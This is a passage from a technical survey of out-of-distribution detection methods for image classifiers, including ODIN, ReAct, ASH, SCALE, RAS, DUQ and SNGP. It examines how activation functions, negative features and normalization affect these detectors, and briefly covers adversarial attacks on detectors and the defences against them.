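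The method worked less well when the test images differed from the training images only in their classes. Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. They tested it on photographs of other objects and on quick drawings of the same objects. For the photographs of new objects, AUROC was 75.1% with maximum softmax probability, 69.9% with ODIN and 69.8% with Generalized ODIN. For the drawings, it was 78.8%, 96.4% and 96.9%. Both forms of ODIN were evidently reacting mainly to the change of style. Detecting that change may be useful, but a detector that does so may not recognize new kinds of object.

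ODIN also cannot solve the problem of high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that its input step increases confidence, so it makes an overconfident prediction even more confident. Along a ray, a ReLU network's lead m keeps growing, while the step adds only a constant. The cosine score of Generalized ODIN does not keep growing, because it depends only on the direction of the features. Far along the ray, the features approach a fixed direction, so the score approaches a constant, but that constant can be high.

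### ODIN on ImageNet networks

Hassan and colleagues ran ODIN on six pretrained ImageNet networks. The three older networks use ReLU, capped at 6 in MobileNet-V2, and the three newer ones use SiLU or GELU. The figures are averages over five sets of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, scenes and textures.

| Network | Activation function | Normalization | FPR95, softmax (%) | FPR95, ODIN (%) | AUROC, softmax (%) | AUROC, ODIN (%) |
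|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | batch | 65.45 | 54.01 | 82.98 | 87.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | ReLU | batch | 64.56 | 51.23 | 82.72 | 87.39 |
| MobileNet-V2 | capped ReLU | batch | 71.34 | 58.65 | 80.70 | 86.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SiLU | batch | 67.13 | 68.18 | 82.48 | 78.41 |
| ConvNeXt-B | GELU | layer | 78.13 | 77.55 | 74.25 | 58.96 |
| Swin-B | GELU | layer | 61.26 | 85.55 | 81.84 | 46.43 |

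ODIN lowers FPR95 by 11 to 13 points in all three ReLU networks but does not help in any of the smooth ones. On EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-B, FPR95 hardly changes, but AUROC falls by 4 and 15 points respectively. On Swin-B, a transformer, ODIN does worse than chance, scoring unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones more often than not.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if smoothness helped. But it is weak evidence that smoothness hurts, because the networks differ in many other ways. The ResNet-18 comparison suggests that these other differences are responsible, since ODIN kept a lead of 28 to 31 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-100 with every activation function.

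Normalization is one possible explanation, which Hassan and colleagues mention along with the activation functions. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B use layer normalization, which can remove information about the overall size of an image's features. EfficientNet-B0 uses batch normalization, like the ReLU networks, so layer normalization cannot explain its result. But it also contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which none of the three ReLU networks has.

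Newer networks also usually train for longer, with heavier data augmentation and with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The network reaches this target when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln(9,001), or about 9.1. At high temperatures ODIN measures almost exactly this gap. Label smoothing penalizes larger gaps, so it could remove some of the difference ODIN relies on.

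The energy score helps to locate the problem because it uses the logits but does not perturb the input. Its FPR95 was 78.48% on Swin-B, also much worse than that of maximum softmax probability, and 80.50% on EfficientNet-B0. At least part of the problem in these two networks therefore seems to come from the logits rather than the gradient. On ConvNeXt-B, which uses GELU and layer normalization as Swin-B does, the energy score's FPR95 was 50.31%, far better than that of either ODIN or maximum softmax probability.

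Tuning is another possible cause. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on unfamiliar images, but Hassan and colleagues used no held-out set of such images. If the best step depends on a network's gradients and curvature, settings chosen without unfamiliar images may suit some networks much better than others. Running ODIN on each network with no step, and then with several step sizes, would separate the effect of the step from that of the temperature.

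Detection performance also depends on the choice of unfamiliar images. On two harder sets, whose images resemble ImageNet classes more closely, ODIN improved the FPR95 of the ReLU ResNet-50 by less than one point. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) kept one image encoder fixed and changed only the type of image. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability was 87.9% when the familiar images came from ImageNet and the unfamiliar ones were plants and animals, but 29.9% on microscope images of tissue. They did not test ODIN, but their result shows that a detector can fall below chance with no change in the activation function.

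A controlled test would compare ResNet-50 models trained with ReLU and with GELU under the same recipe, each with and without label smoothing. Until someone does this, the results from the six networks mainly show that ODIN's gains on older architectures do not carry over to newer ones.

### Attacks on detection scores

An attacker can target the detector instead of the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of attack. One alters an unfamiliar input so that the detector accepts it as familiar. For example, a car's vision system could accept an altered photograph of a mailbox and then classify it as a stop sign. The other alters a familiar input, such as a real stop sign, so that the detector rejects it.

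Both attacks use PGD. The attacker raises the confidence on an unfamiliar image by making the class probabilities as uneven as possible, and makes them as equal as possible for a familiar image. With only 10 steps and changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value, these attacks defeated ODIN, maximum softmax probability and several other detectors, including outlier exposure, which trains the network to have low confidence on a large set of additional images. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised outlier exposure's false positive rate by as much as 95.52 points.

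ODIN is a natural target because its input step already makes part of the change an attacker would make. Its largest original step, 0.004, is almost exactly 1/255. ODIN relies on unfamiliar images gaining little confidence from one such step, but an attacker can take several steps within the same distance and recompute the gradient each time. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested ODIN against ImageNet photographs altered with a limit of 16, and the detector missed 97.4% of them.

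Detectors that use scores other than softmax share this weakness. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the attack follows the gradient of whatever score the detector uses. The detector had confidently accepted a photograph of a crab, but a very small change to the image moved its score to the far end of the range for unfamiliar images. *HALO* (2025) includes an attack on class probabilities that suits ODIN and similar detectors. This attack also substantially lowered the AUROC of a detector based on distances between features, even though it wasn't designed for it.

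Some attacks need no gradients. In *ATOM* (2020), the attacker makes 75 corrupted versions of each out-of-distribution image, using ordinary effects such as blur and noise, and submits the one that the detector scores as most in-distribution. The attack uses only the detector's output, so gradient masking could not distort a comparison of activation functions under it.

Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence, ALOE, which uses adversarial training to teach the network to classify altered familiar images correctly and to give every class equal probability for altered images from an additional dataset. ALOE raised AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.59 points on CIFAR-100, and combining it with ODIN improved detection further. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the familiar images, did less well, so robust classification does not by itself give robust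 detection. A version that left the additional images unaltered also did less well than ALOE.

Smooth activation functions might help ALOE, because it uses PGD during training and smooth activations improved adversarial training on ImageNet. They might also give an attacker better gradients. Chen and colleagues used the same DenseNet architecture throughout, so their results don't show which effect is larger. Dang and colleagues varied the activation function in adversarial training but measured only classification accuracy. No study appears to have attacked an OOD detector while changing only the activation function.

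## Detectors that read the last features

Maximum softmax probability, energy and ODIN all start from a network's logits. Other detectors start from the penultimate features, the vector that enters the final linear layer. Three well-known ones, ReAct, ASH and SCALE, edit these features, pass the result through the same final layer and compute the energy score from the new logits.

The theory behind ReAct and SCALE assumes features that are never negative, as in a ReLU network. GELU and SiLU can produce negative features. If one of these detectors does worse with GELU, the cause may be these negative features rather than the function's smoothness.

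### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar photographs made some penultimate features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 unusually large. Large features can produce large logits, which make the image look familiar. ReAct therefore caps every feature aⱼ at a threshold c:

aⱼ → min(aⱼ, c)

Suppose the clipping threshold c is 1 and the score is the sum of three features. An unfamiliar image with features (0.3, 0.4, 6) has a score of 6.7, and a familiar one with (0.9, 1.2, 0.8) has a score of 2.9. After clipping, the scores are 1.7 and 2.7, so the familiar image now scores higher.

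Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of the features of familiar images lie below it, which gave a threshold of 1 for this network. With this setting, ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%, but clipping at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.62%. They chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no unfamiliar photographs for tuning.

ASH (2023) and SCALE (2024) use the ratio

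r = Q / Qₚ

where Q is the sum of all features and Qₚ is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. SCALE multiplies every feature by eʳ. The version of ASH called ASH-S multiplies the features above the percentile by eʳ and sets the rest to zero. A simpler version, ASH-P, also sets the lower features to zero but leaves the others unchanged. According to Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the work on SCALE showed that ASH owes its success mainly to the rescaling and not to the pruning.

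Suppose a familiar image has the features (4, 2, 1, 1), an unfamiliar one has (5, 3, 0, 0), and Qₚ is the sum of the larger half. Both vectors add up to 8. The ratio of the total to Qₚ is 8/6 for the familiar image and 8/8 for the unfamiliar one, so SCALE multiplies their features by 3.79 and 2.72. SCALE helps when familiar images spread their activity over more features than unfamiliar ones do.

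SCALE's theory predicts a benefit when familiar images have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation in their features than unfamiliar ones. ReLU does not guarantee this. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that the condition held in only one of four standard test set-ups, although all four had non-negative features.

### Negative features and the ratio r

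If all features are non-negative, Qₚ cannot exceed Q, so the ratio r is at least 1 and SCALE always enlarges the features. Guglielmo and Masana point out that negative features remove this guarantee. The next table keeps the two largest features fixed and changes the lower two.

| Features | Q | Qₚ | r | Multiplier eʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | 8 | 6 | 8/6 | 3.79 |
| (4, 2, −2, −3) | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1.18 |
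| (4, 2, −3, −4) | −1 | 6 | −1/6 | 0.85 |

In the last row, SCALE shrinks the features it was meant to enlarge. This is harmful when r is lower for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but would not be if the multiplier were the same for every image.

Even the small negative outputs of SiLU can cause this if there are enough of them. Suppose a familiar image has 100 features of 1 and 900 of −0.1, and Qₚ is the sum of the top 100. Then Q is 10, Qₚ is 100 and r is 0.1. An unfamiliar image has 100 features of 0.5 and 900 of −0.01, so Q is 41, Qₚ is 50 and r is 0.82. Rescaling raises the sum of the large features from 100 to about 111 for the familiar image and from 50 to about 114 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image now has the larger sum. If the negative values were zero, r would be 1 for both images and the order would not change.

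Pruning has a different problem when features can be negative. With ReLU, the lowest features are the ones nearest zero, so removing them changes the logits little. In the vector (4, 2, −2, −3), however, the lowest feature is −3, which is larger in magnitude than the 2 that ASH keeps, so setting it to zero can change the logits a great deal.

ReAct does not use r and does not change negative features. Sun and colleagues modelled the features as rectified Gaussians (normal distributions with the negative part set to zero) because ReLU features have no negative values. But clipping unusually large values can still help when features do not follow that distribution.

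The ratio also depends on differences between images that do not affect classification. Zöngür and colleagues note that an ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features but only 1,000 classes. At least 1,048 independent directions in feature space therefore leave all the logits unchanged. A shift along one of them can change which features are largest, and so which features ASH removes. Two networks could classify every image identically and still produce very different SCALE ratios.

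### Replacing ReLU in a ResNet-18

Hassan and colleagues ran the most direct test of activation functions for these detectors. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh, then applied nine existing detectors to each network. Besides the ones described above, they used three others:

- DICE keeps only the final-layer weights that contribute most to each class.
- GradNorm measures the size of a gradient in the final layer.
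- KNN measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest features of training images.

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. C10 and C100 stand for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Detector | C10, ReLU | C10, SiLU | C10, GELU | C10, tanh | C100, ReLU | C100, SiLU | C100, GELU | C100, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.43 | 47.27 | 49.18 | 48.57 | 80.40 | 81.32 | 79.90 | 81.57 |
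| ODIN | 28.98 | 19.34 | 18.17 | 19.30 | 66.06 | 67.90 | 65.08 | 66.21 |
| Energy | 35.61 | 22.28 | 21.46 | 25.97 | 70.86 | 71.07 | 69.34 | 70.73 |
| GradNorm | 32.98 | 27.83 | 26.43 | 32.55 | 67.11 | 72.73 | 72.37 | 73.57 |
| KNN | 30.43 | 26.86 | 26.66 | 27.51 | 67.00 | 83.83 | 62.12 | 83.45 |
| ReAct | 30.14 | 21.61 | 18.99 | 25.59 | 59.43 | 59.90 | 59.13 | 66.95 |
| DICE | 30.92 | 19.39 | 16.49 | 19.53 | 56.90 | 55.41 | 58.32 | 59.74 |
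| ASH-S | 21.83 | 21.01 | 16.77 | 23.17 | 54.50 | 54.57 | 51.72 | 59.40 |
| SCALE | 21.74 | 21.03 | 15.76 | 24.50 | 48.10 | 52.77 | 48.79 | 56.40 |

On CIFAR-10, the smooth networks did better than the ReLU network in 25 of 27 comparisons. The softmax, ODIN and energy detectors improved by 9 to 14 points. Taken alone, this is the best evidence so far that smooth activation functions help OOD detection.

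The advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the smooth networks did better in only 8 of 27 comparisons. Results for softmax, ODIN and energy changed by less than two points with every function. If a continuous derivative generally made these scores more reliable, it should have helped on both datasets.

The CIFAR-10 advantage may also come partly from an unusually weak ReLU network. Hassan and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 results show that ReLU networks can do much better. With the energy score, FPR95 was 26.04% on ResNet-34 and 22.44% on WRN-28-10, close to the 21% to 26% of the smooth ResNet-18 networks. The 27 comparisons are also not independent, because every detector in a column uses the same kind of trained network. The paper reports one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs.

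Guglielmo and Masana's tests of three ReLU ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, give an idea of how much such results vary by chance. The standard deviation of the energy score's FPR95 on a single set of unfamiliar images averaged 6.8 points, compared with 1.9 points on CIFAR-100. A gain of 9 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 is probably not all chance, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

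SCALE can improve detection in one network and worsen it in another of the same design. Two studies tested it on ResNet-18 networks that used the same activation function, ReLU, and were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Hassan and colleagues found that SCALE raised the energy score's AUROC from 94.04% to 98.13%, while Guglielmo and Masana found that it lowered the AUROC from 91.79% to 84.91%.

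### The effect of sign in the ResNet-18 test

The detectors that edit features behave differently from the simple scores. The next table shows how many points each detector lowered the energy score's FPR95 by on CIFAR-100. In a ResNet, the penultimate features are averages of the last activation function's outputs, so no feature can be lower than the function's lowest output.

| Function | Lowest possible feature | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
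|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| GELU | about −0.17 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| SiLU | about −0.28 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| tanh | −1 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 14.3 |

SCALE's gain shrinks steadily as the activation function allows more negative features, as the argument about r predicts. The size of the derivative jump cannot explain the order of the last three rows, because GELU, SiLU and tanh are all smooth. But there are only four networks, and ASH-S, which uses the same ratio, does not show this trend.

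A simpler explanation for ReAct's small gain with tanh is that a tanh feature can never exceed 1, so the function already limits the large values that ReAct is meant to clip.

Hassan and colleagues' results for GELU do not support their conclusion that existing detectors struggle with activation functions other than ReLU, particularly on CIFAR-100. GELU did better than ReLU with six of the nine detectors, and the average difference was less than half a point. SCALE still worked in the smooth networks, where it lowered FPR95 by 14 to 21 points.

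They attribute the problem to sparsity. ReLU sets many values to exactly zero, while the other functions leave few values at zero, and they think ASH and SCALE implicitly assume many zeros. In the SiLU network, the averaged features of familiar images also overlapped heavily with those of texture images. But GELU produces about as few exact zeros as SiLU, and its results are close to ReLU's.

The KNN results are also hard to attribute to the shape of the activation function. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 62.12% with GELU and 83.83% with SiLU, although the two functions have very similar shapes. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how training turned out, which repeated runs could test.

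Tuning adds further uncertainty. Hassan and colleagues chose each detector's settings by its published selection rules, without using any unfamiliar images. A rule that gives a good percentile for ReLU features may give a worse one for tanh features, whose values are distributed differently.

Much of the difference between activation functions disappears when their own method, DAVIS, is applied to the same networks, which suggests that the smooth networks contain nearly the same information as the ReLU network. Before the averaging step, each feature is a small map of values, one for each region of the image. One version of DAVIS uses the largest value in each map instead of the average. Combined with DICE, this version had an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 33.38% with ReLU, 36.24% with SiLU, 34.06% with GELU and 34.15% with tanh. On CIFAR-10, all four results were between 10.46% and 10.96%.

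### Pretrained ImageNet networks

The failures are much larger on some pretrained networks. Guglielmo and Masana applied the detectors to several ImageNet networks and averaged AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images. Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), is in the last column.

| Network | Activation function | Energy (%) | ReAct (%) | ASH-P (%) | ASH-S (%) | SCALE (%) | RAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
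| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 84.03 | 87.15 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SiLU | 76.76 | 84.27 | 63.24 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
| ConvNeXt-T | GELU | 69.36 | 77.87 | 31.68 | 32.59 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ConvNeXt-B | GELU | 59.36 | 80.85 | 16.89 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | GELU | 72.35 | 79.12 | 22.32 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

SCALE was the best of these detectors on ResNet-50 but did worse than the plain energy score on three of the four smooth networks. Both versions of ASH fell far below 50% on the GELU networks, so they mostly ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Guglielmo and Masana tuned the competing detectors on held-out unfamiliar images and reported their best settings.

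They attribute the failure of ASH-S and SCALE to the ratio r. But r cannot fully explain ASH's failure, because ASH-P does not use it and did even worse than ASH-S on the three GELU networks. The larger problem is probably that both versions of ASH remove the most negative features. SCALE keeps those features, and its results were much less extreme. On ConvNeXt-B it improved on the energy score by almost six points.

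ReAct improved on the energy score in every row, by 3 to 21 points, so feature editing can still help when some features are negative. Negative features do cause problems for methods that sum the features or treat the lowest ones as unimportant.

### Where the negative features come from

GELU is probably not the source of strongly negative features in ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, because its output never falls below about −0.17. In both architectures, each block applies a linear layer after GELU, and that layer's outputs can have either sign. The features then go through layer normalization just before the final classifier.

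Because layer normalization gives the values in each vector a mean of 0, some must be negative unless all the original values were equal. The layer then multiplies each value by a learned factor gⱼ and adds a learned constant βⱼ:

aⱼ = gⱼ · (zⱼ − mean(z)) / std(z) + βⱼ

If every gⱼ is 1 and every βⱼ is 0, then Q and the ratio r are 0 for every image, so SCALE multiplies all features by e⁰, or 1, and has no effect. In a trained network, the learned factors and constants allow Q to vary, but nothing makes it vary in a way that separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The same would be true if ReLU replaced GELU inside the blocks, as long as the final normalization stayed.

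EfficientNet-B0 provides better evidence that the activation function is responsible. Its last SiLU comes directly before the averaging step, as in the CIFAR ResNet-18, so its features can be slightly negative but never below −0.28. SCALE lowered AUROC on this network from 76.76% to 59.05%. Hassan and colleagues found a similar drop, from 75.60% to 56.31%, with a partly different set of test images.

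But SCALE helped the SiLU ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, even though that network's features have the same lower limit. SiLU's negative outputs may be necessary for the failure on EfficientNet-B0, but they are not sufficient. Whether SCALE helps could depend on how many features are slightly negative and how that number differs between familiar and unfamiliar images.

A second version of DAVIS gives indirect support for the role of sign. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation of each feature map to its average:

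aⱼ = meanⱼ + γ · stdⱼ

A standard deviation is never negative, so adding it can turn a slightly negative feature into a positive one. With γ = 2, an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a feature of 0.3. On EfficientNet-B0, this change lowered SCALE's FPR95 from 98.68% to 46.99%. On the three networks with ReLU or capped ReLU, it lowered FPR95 by only 2 to 6 points, although with a smaller γ of 0.5. The standard deviation also adds information about the image, so the change in sign cannot account for all of the improvement on EfficientNet-B0. Still, it is hard to explain by that information alone why FPR95 fell by 52 points on EfficientNet-B0 and by at most 6 on the other networks.

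Hassan and colleagues also suspect normalization, and cite an argument from the ReAct paper by Sun and colleagues. The argument is that batch normalization uses averages and variances from the training data, which can be wrong for unfamiliar images and produce the unusually large features. Sun and colleagues tested this by recalculating the averages and variances on a batch of unfamiliar plant photographs. The energy score's AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct.

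This argument does not apply to layer normalization, which calculates its mean and standard deviation from each image separately. ReAct can still help when each image is normalized separately. Sun and colleagues tested it on a network with group normalization, a closely related method that normalizes groups of channels within each image, and found that it lowered average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58%.

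### Two different results for ConvNeXt-B

Hassan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 87.33% for the energy score on ConvNeXt-B, while Guglielmo and Masana measured 59.36%. Some of this gap could come from the test images, since the two averages share only three of their five sets. Hassan and colleagues also tested the other two sets that Guglielmo and Masana used, but separately, so the next table gives their averages recalculated over the same five sets.

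| Network | Detector | AUROC, Hassan and colleagues (%) | AUROC, Guglielmo and Masana (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ASH-S | 88.8 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Energy | 82.6 | 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ReAct | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ASH-S | 80.4 | 26.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | SCALE | 83.2 | 65.2 |

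The results for ResNet-50 agree to within two points, so the test images and the detector code are probably similar. On ConvNeXt-B, the choice of test images accounts for only about 5 points of the 28-point difference between the two energy scores.

The two groups may have used different trained weights or prepared the images differently. ConvNeXt-B exists in more than one trained version. Guglielmo and Masana tested one with 83.74% accuracy on ImageNet, and elsewhere in their paper they list one with an accuracy of 86.82%. The groups could also have taken the features from different places, for instance before and after layer normalization. This is a less likely cause because, although it might explain the gap for ASH-S, it cannot explain the gap for the energy score, which uses only the unedited logits.

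ASH-S was close to the energy score in one study and far worse than chance in the other, although the architecture was the same. If different weights caused this difference, then neither GELU nor layer normalization determines whether ASH works, and a comparison between one ReLU network and one GELU network could give almost any result, depending on which trained versions it used.

Hassan and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own experiments. In one benchmark, SCALE's AUROC was 88.14% on ConvNeXt-B but 28.54% on Swin-B, which also uses GELU and layer normalization.

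### Separating sign from smoothness

Comparing ReLU, GELU and SiLU cannot separate the two explanations, because ReLU is the only one without negative outputs and also the only one with a corner. The comparison also needs a smooth function without negative outputs and a function with both a corner and negative outputs.

| | No negative outputs | Negative outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Corner at zero | ReLU | LeakyReLU |
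| Smooth | Softplus, SmoothReLU | SiLU, GELU, tanh |

SmoothReLU, from the ImageNet experiments on adversarial training, suits this purpose well because it is exactly zero for negative inputs. If the sign of the features matters most, SCALE should work about as well with SmoothReLU as with ReLU, and worse with LeakyReLU. If the corner matters most, SCALE should work about as well with LeakyReLU as with ReLU, and about as well with SmoothReLU as with SiLU. Each network would need several training runs because the CIFAR-10 results vary so much.

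Softplus is less suitable for this test because it returns 0.69 for an input of zero, so it could add a positive amount to many features. That would raise Q more than Qₚ and change r for a reason unrelated to smoothness.

Another test would need no new training. In a SiLU network such as EfficientNet-B0, one could add 0.28 to every feature when calculating r, then apply the resulting multiplier to the original features. All the values in the ratio would be non-negative (up to rounding), while the network and its logits before rescaling would stay the same. If SCALE's performance recovered, negative values in the ratio would be the cause of its failure; otherwise, the cause would be something else about the features.

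### Detectors that work on smooth networks

Ranked Activation Shift sorts the features of each training image from largest to smallest, then averages the values at each rank across the images. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the average largest value, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It uses neither the ratio nor the percentile.

Suppose the averages are (5, 2, 0, −1) and a new image has the features (4, −3, 2, −2). RAS turns them into (5, −1, 2, 0). Every image ends up with the same four values, in an order set by its own features. The energy score therefore no longer depends on the overall size of the features, but it still depends on which are high and which are low. RAS works equally well with positive and negative values.

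RAS had an AUROC between 81% and 85% on the four smooth ImageNet networks and needed no tuning. On ResNet-50, where the size of the features is apparently useful, its AUROC was almost four points lower than SCALE's.

Rescaling can also work with negative features. AdaSCALE, a later version of SCALE, sets the percentile separately for each image, based on how much the largest features change when the input changes slightly. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, one version had an AUROC of 84.62% on EfficientNet-B0, 85.79% on ConvNeXt-B and 82.43% on ViT-B/16, slightly higher than RAS on all three. On ResNet-50 it reached 91.62%, also higher than SCALE. It needs an extra backward pass for each image, so it takes longer than SCALE or RAS.

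For Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, Hassan and colleagues got their best results from KNN after adding the standard deviation to each feature. FPR95 fell from 69.14% to 37.17% on Swin-B and from 67.21% to 39.43% on ConvNeXt-B. DAVIS needs a map of values for each feature, so it does not apply directly to early vision transformers, which classify an image from a single vector.

ReAct is the simplest option with fairly consistent results. It improved on the energy score in all four smooth networks that Guglielmo and Masana tested. In Hassan and colleagues' experiments, it raised AUROC from 75.60% to 86.03% on EfficientNet-B0 and from 62.45% to 85.45% on Swin-B. It made almost no difference on ConvNeXt-B, where the energy score already reached an AUROC of 87.33%.

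## Networks built to preserve distances

ReAct, SCALE and similar detectors work with the features a trained network already has. Other methods change the network or its training so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs. An input far from the training data should then have features far from those of the training data.

Researchers who build distance-preserving networks use smoothness deliberately for OOD detection. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) concludes that smooth representations are important for good uncertainty estimates. But smoothness here means a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which a ReLU network can meet even though it has corners.

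### Feature collapse

A classifier needs only the information that separates its training classes. If it discards everything else, an unfamiliar input can end up with the same features as a familiar one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse.

In their example, each input has two coordinates, both usually close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second coordinate, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). Whether that is a mistake depends on what the second coordinate measures. An extreme value should raise an alarm if the coordinate is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

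The usual remedy is a two-sided condition on the function h that turns an input into features:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

Here L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound, called smoothness, stops small changes in the input from having large effects. The lower bound, called sensitivity, keeps different inputs apart.

The upper bound alone does not prevent feature collapse. A constant function gives every input the same features, yet it satisfies the bound for any L₂ because the distance between its outputs is always 0. Robustness proofs based on a small Lipschitz constant need only the upper bound, so feature collapse could still occur in networks built for these proofs.

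The lower bound cannot hold for every possible image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and WRN-28-10 reduces them to 640 features. Any continuous function that makes this reduction gives some different inputs the same features. At best, the bound holds for a smaller set of inputs, such as natural images.

### DUQ: a penalty on the gradient

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which replaces softmax with distances to a central point, or centroid, for each class. The score for class c is

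K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

where e_c is the centroid, n is its number of dimensions, W_c is a learned matrix and σ sets the scale. The largest K_c is close to 1 when the features lie near a centroid and close to 0 when they are far from all of them. As in a radial basis network, confidence can therefore fall far from the data, but only if the features move away as the input does.

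To encourage this, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c(x)‖² − 1 )²

The two-sided penalty pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 from above and below. A one-sided version penalizes only lengths above 1, so it encourages smoothness but not sensitivity to changes in the input. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the one-sided penalty was no better than none, and the network stayed confident in places without training data. With the two-sided penalty, the network was confident only near the data.

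For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the two-sided penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by one point. But an ordinary softmax network reached 90.6%, so much of the gain only made up for DUQ's weaker performance without the penalty. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the best penalty raised AUROC only from 94.8% to 95.5%, and strong penalties lowered it.

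They call their explanation of the penalty speculative. A gradient has only one direction at each point, and the penalty does not control what happens at right angles to it. For example, a function that returns the first coordinate has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero, but it ignores the second coordinate.

DUQ is also hard to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and attributes them to the gradient penalty. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also failed to train DUQ on CIFAR-100, but they attribute the failure to unstable centroids.

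### SNGP: limits on the weights

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, obtained both bounds from residual connections. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and a stack of L such blocks multiplies it by a factor between (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ.

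These bounds become loose in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, distances could shrink to about 0.02% of their original size or grow 130-fold.

Liu and colleagues keep α small with spectral normalization, which scales down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit c so that its norm equals c. If g consists of one linear layer followed by ReLU, α is at most c. With GELU, α could be as large as 1.13c, so a limit of 0.95 would guarantee the lower bound for ReLU but not for GELU.

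SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) combines this normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, which becomes less certain as the features move away from those of the training data. Liu and colleagues also tested each part separately on WRN-28-10. The table gives their results as AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) in percent, averaged over 10 runs. Higher is better, but the figures are not comparable with AUROC.

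| Network | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| Spectral normalization only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| SNGP | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 78.0 |

In networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped alone, but together they added 4 to 6 points. This fits the theory, because an output layer that measures distances needs features that preserve them. The large gains in the first column are harder to interpret because the baseline may be unusually weak. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 10 points lower on house numbers than the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, although CIFAR-10 is the easier task.

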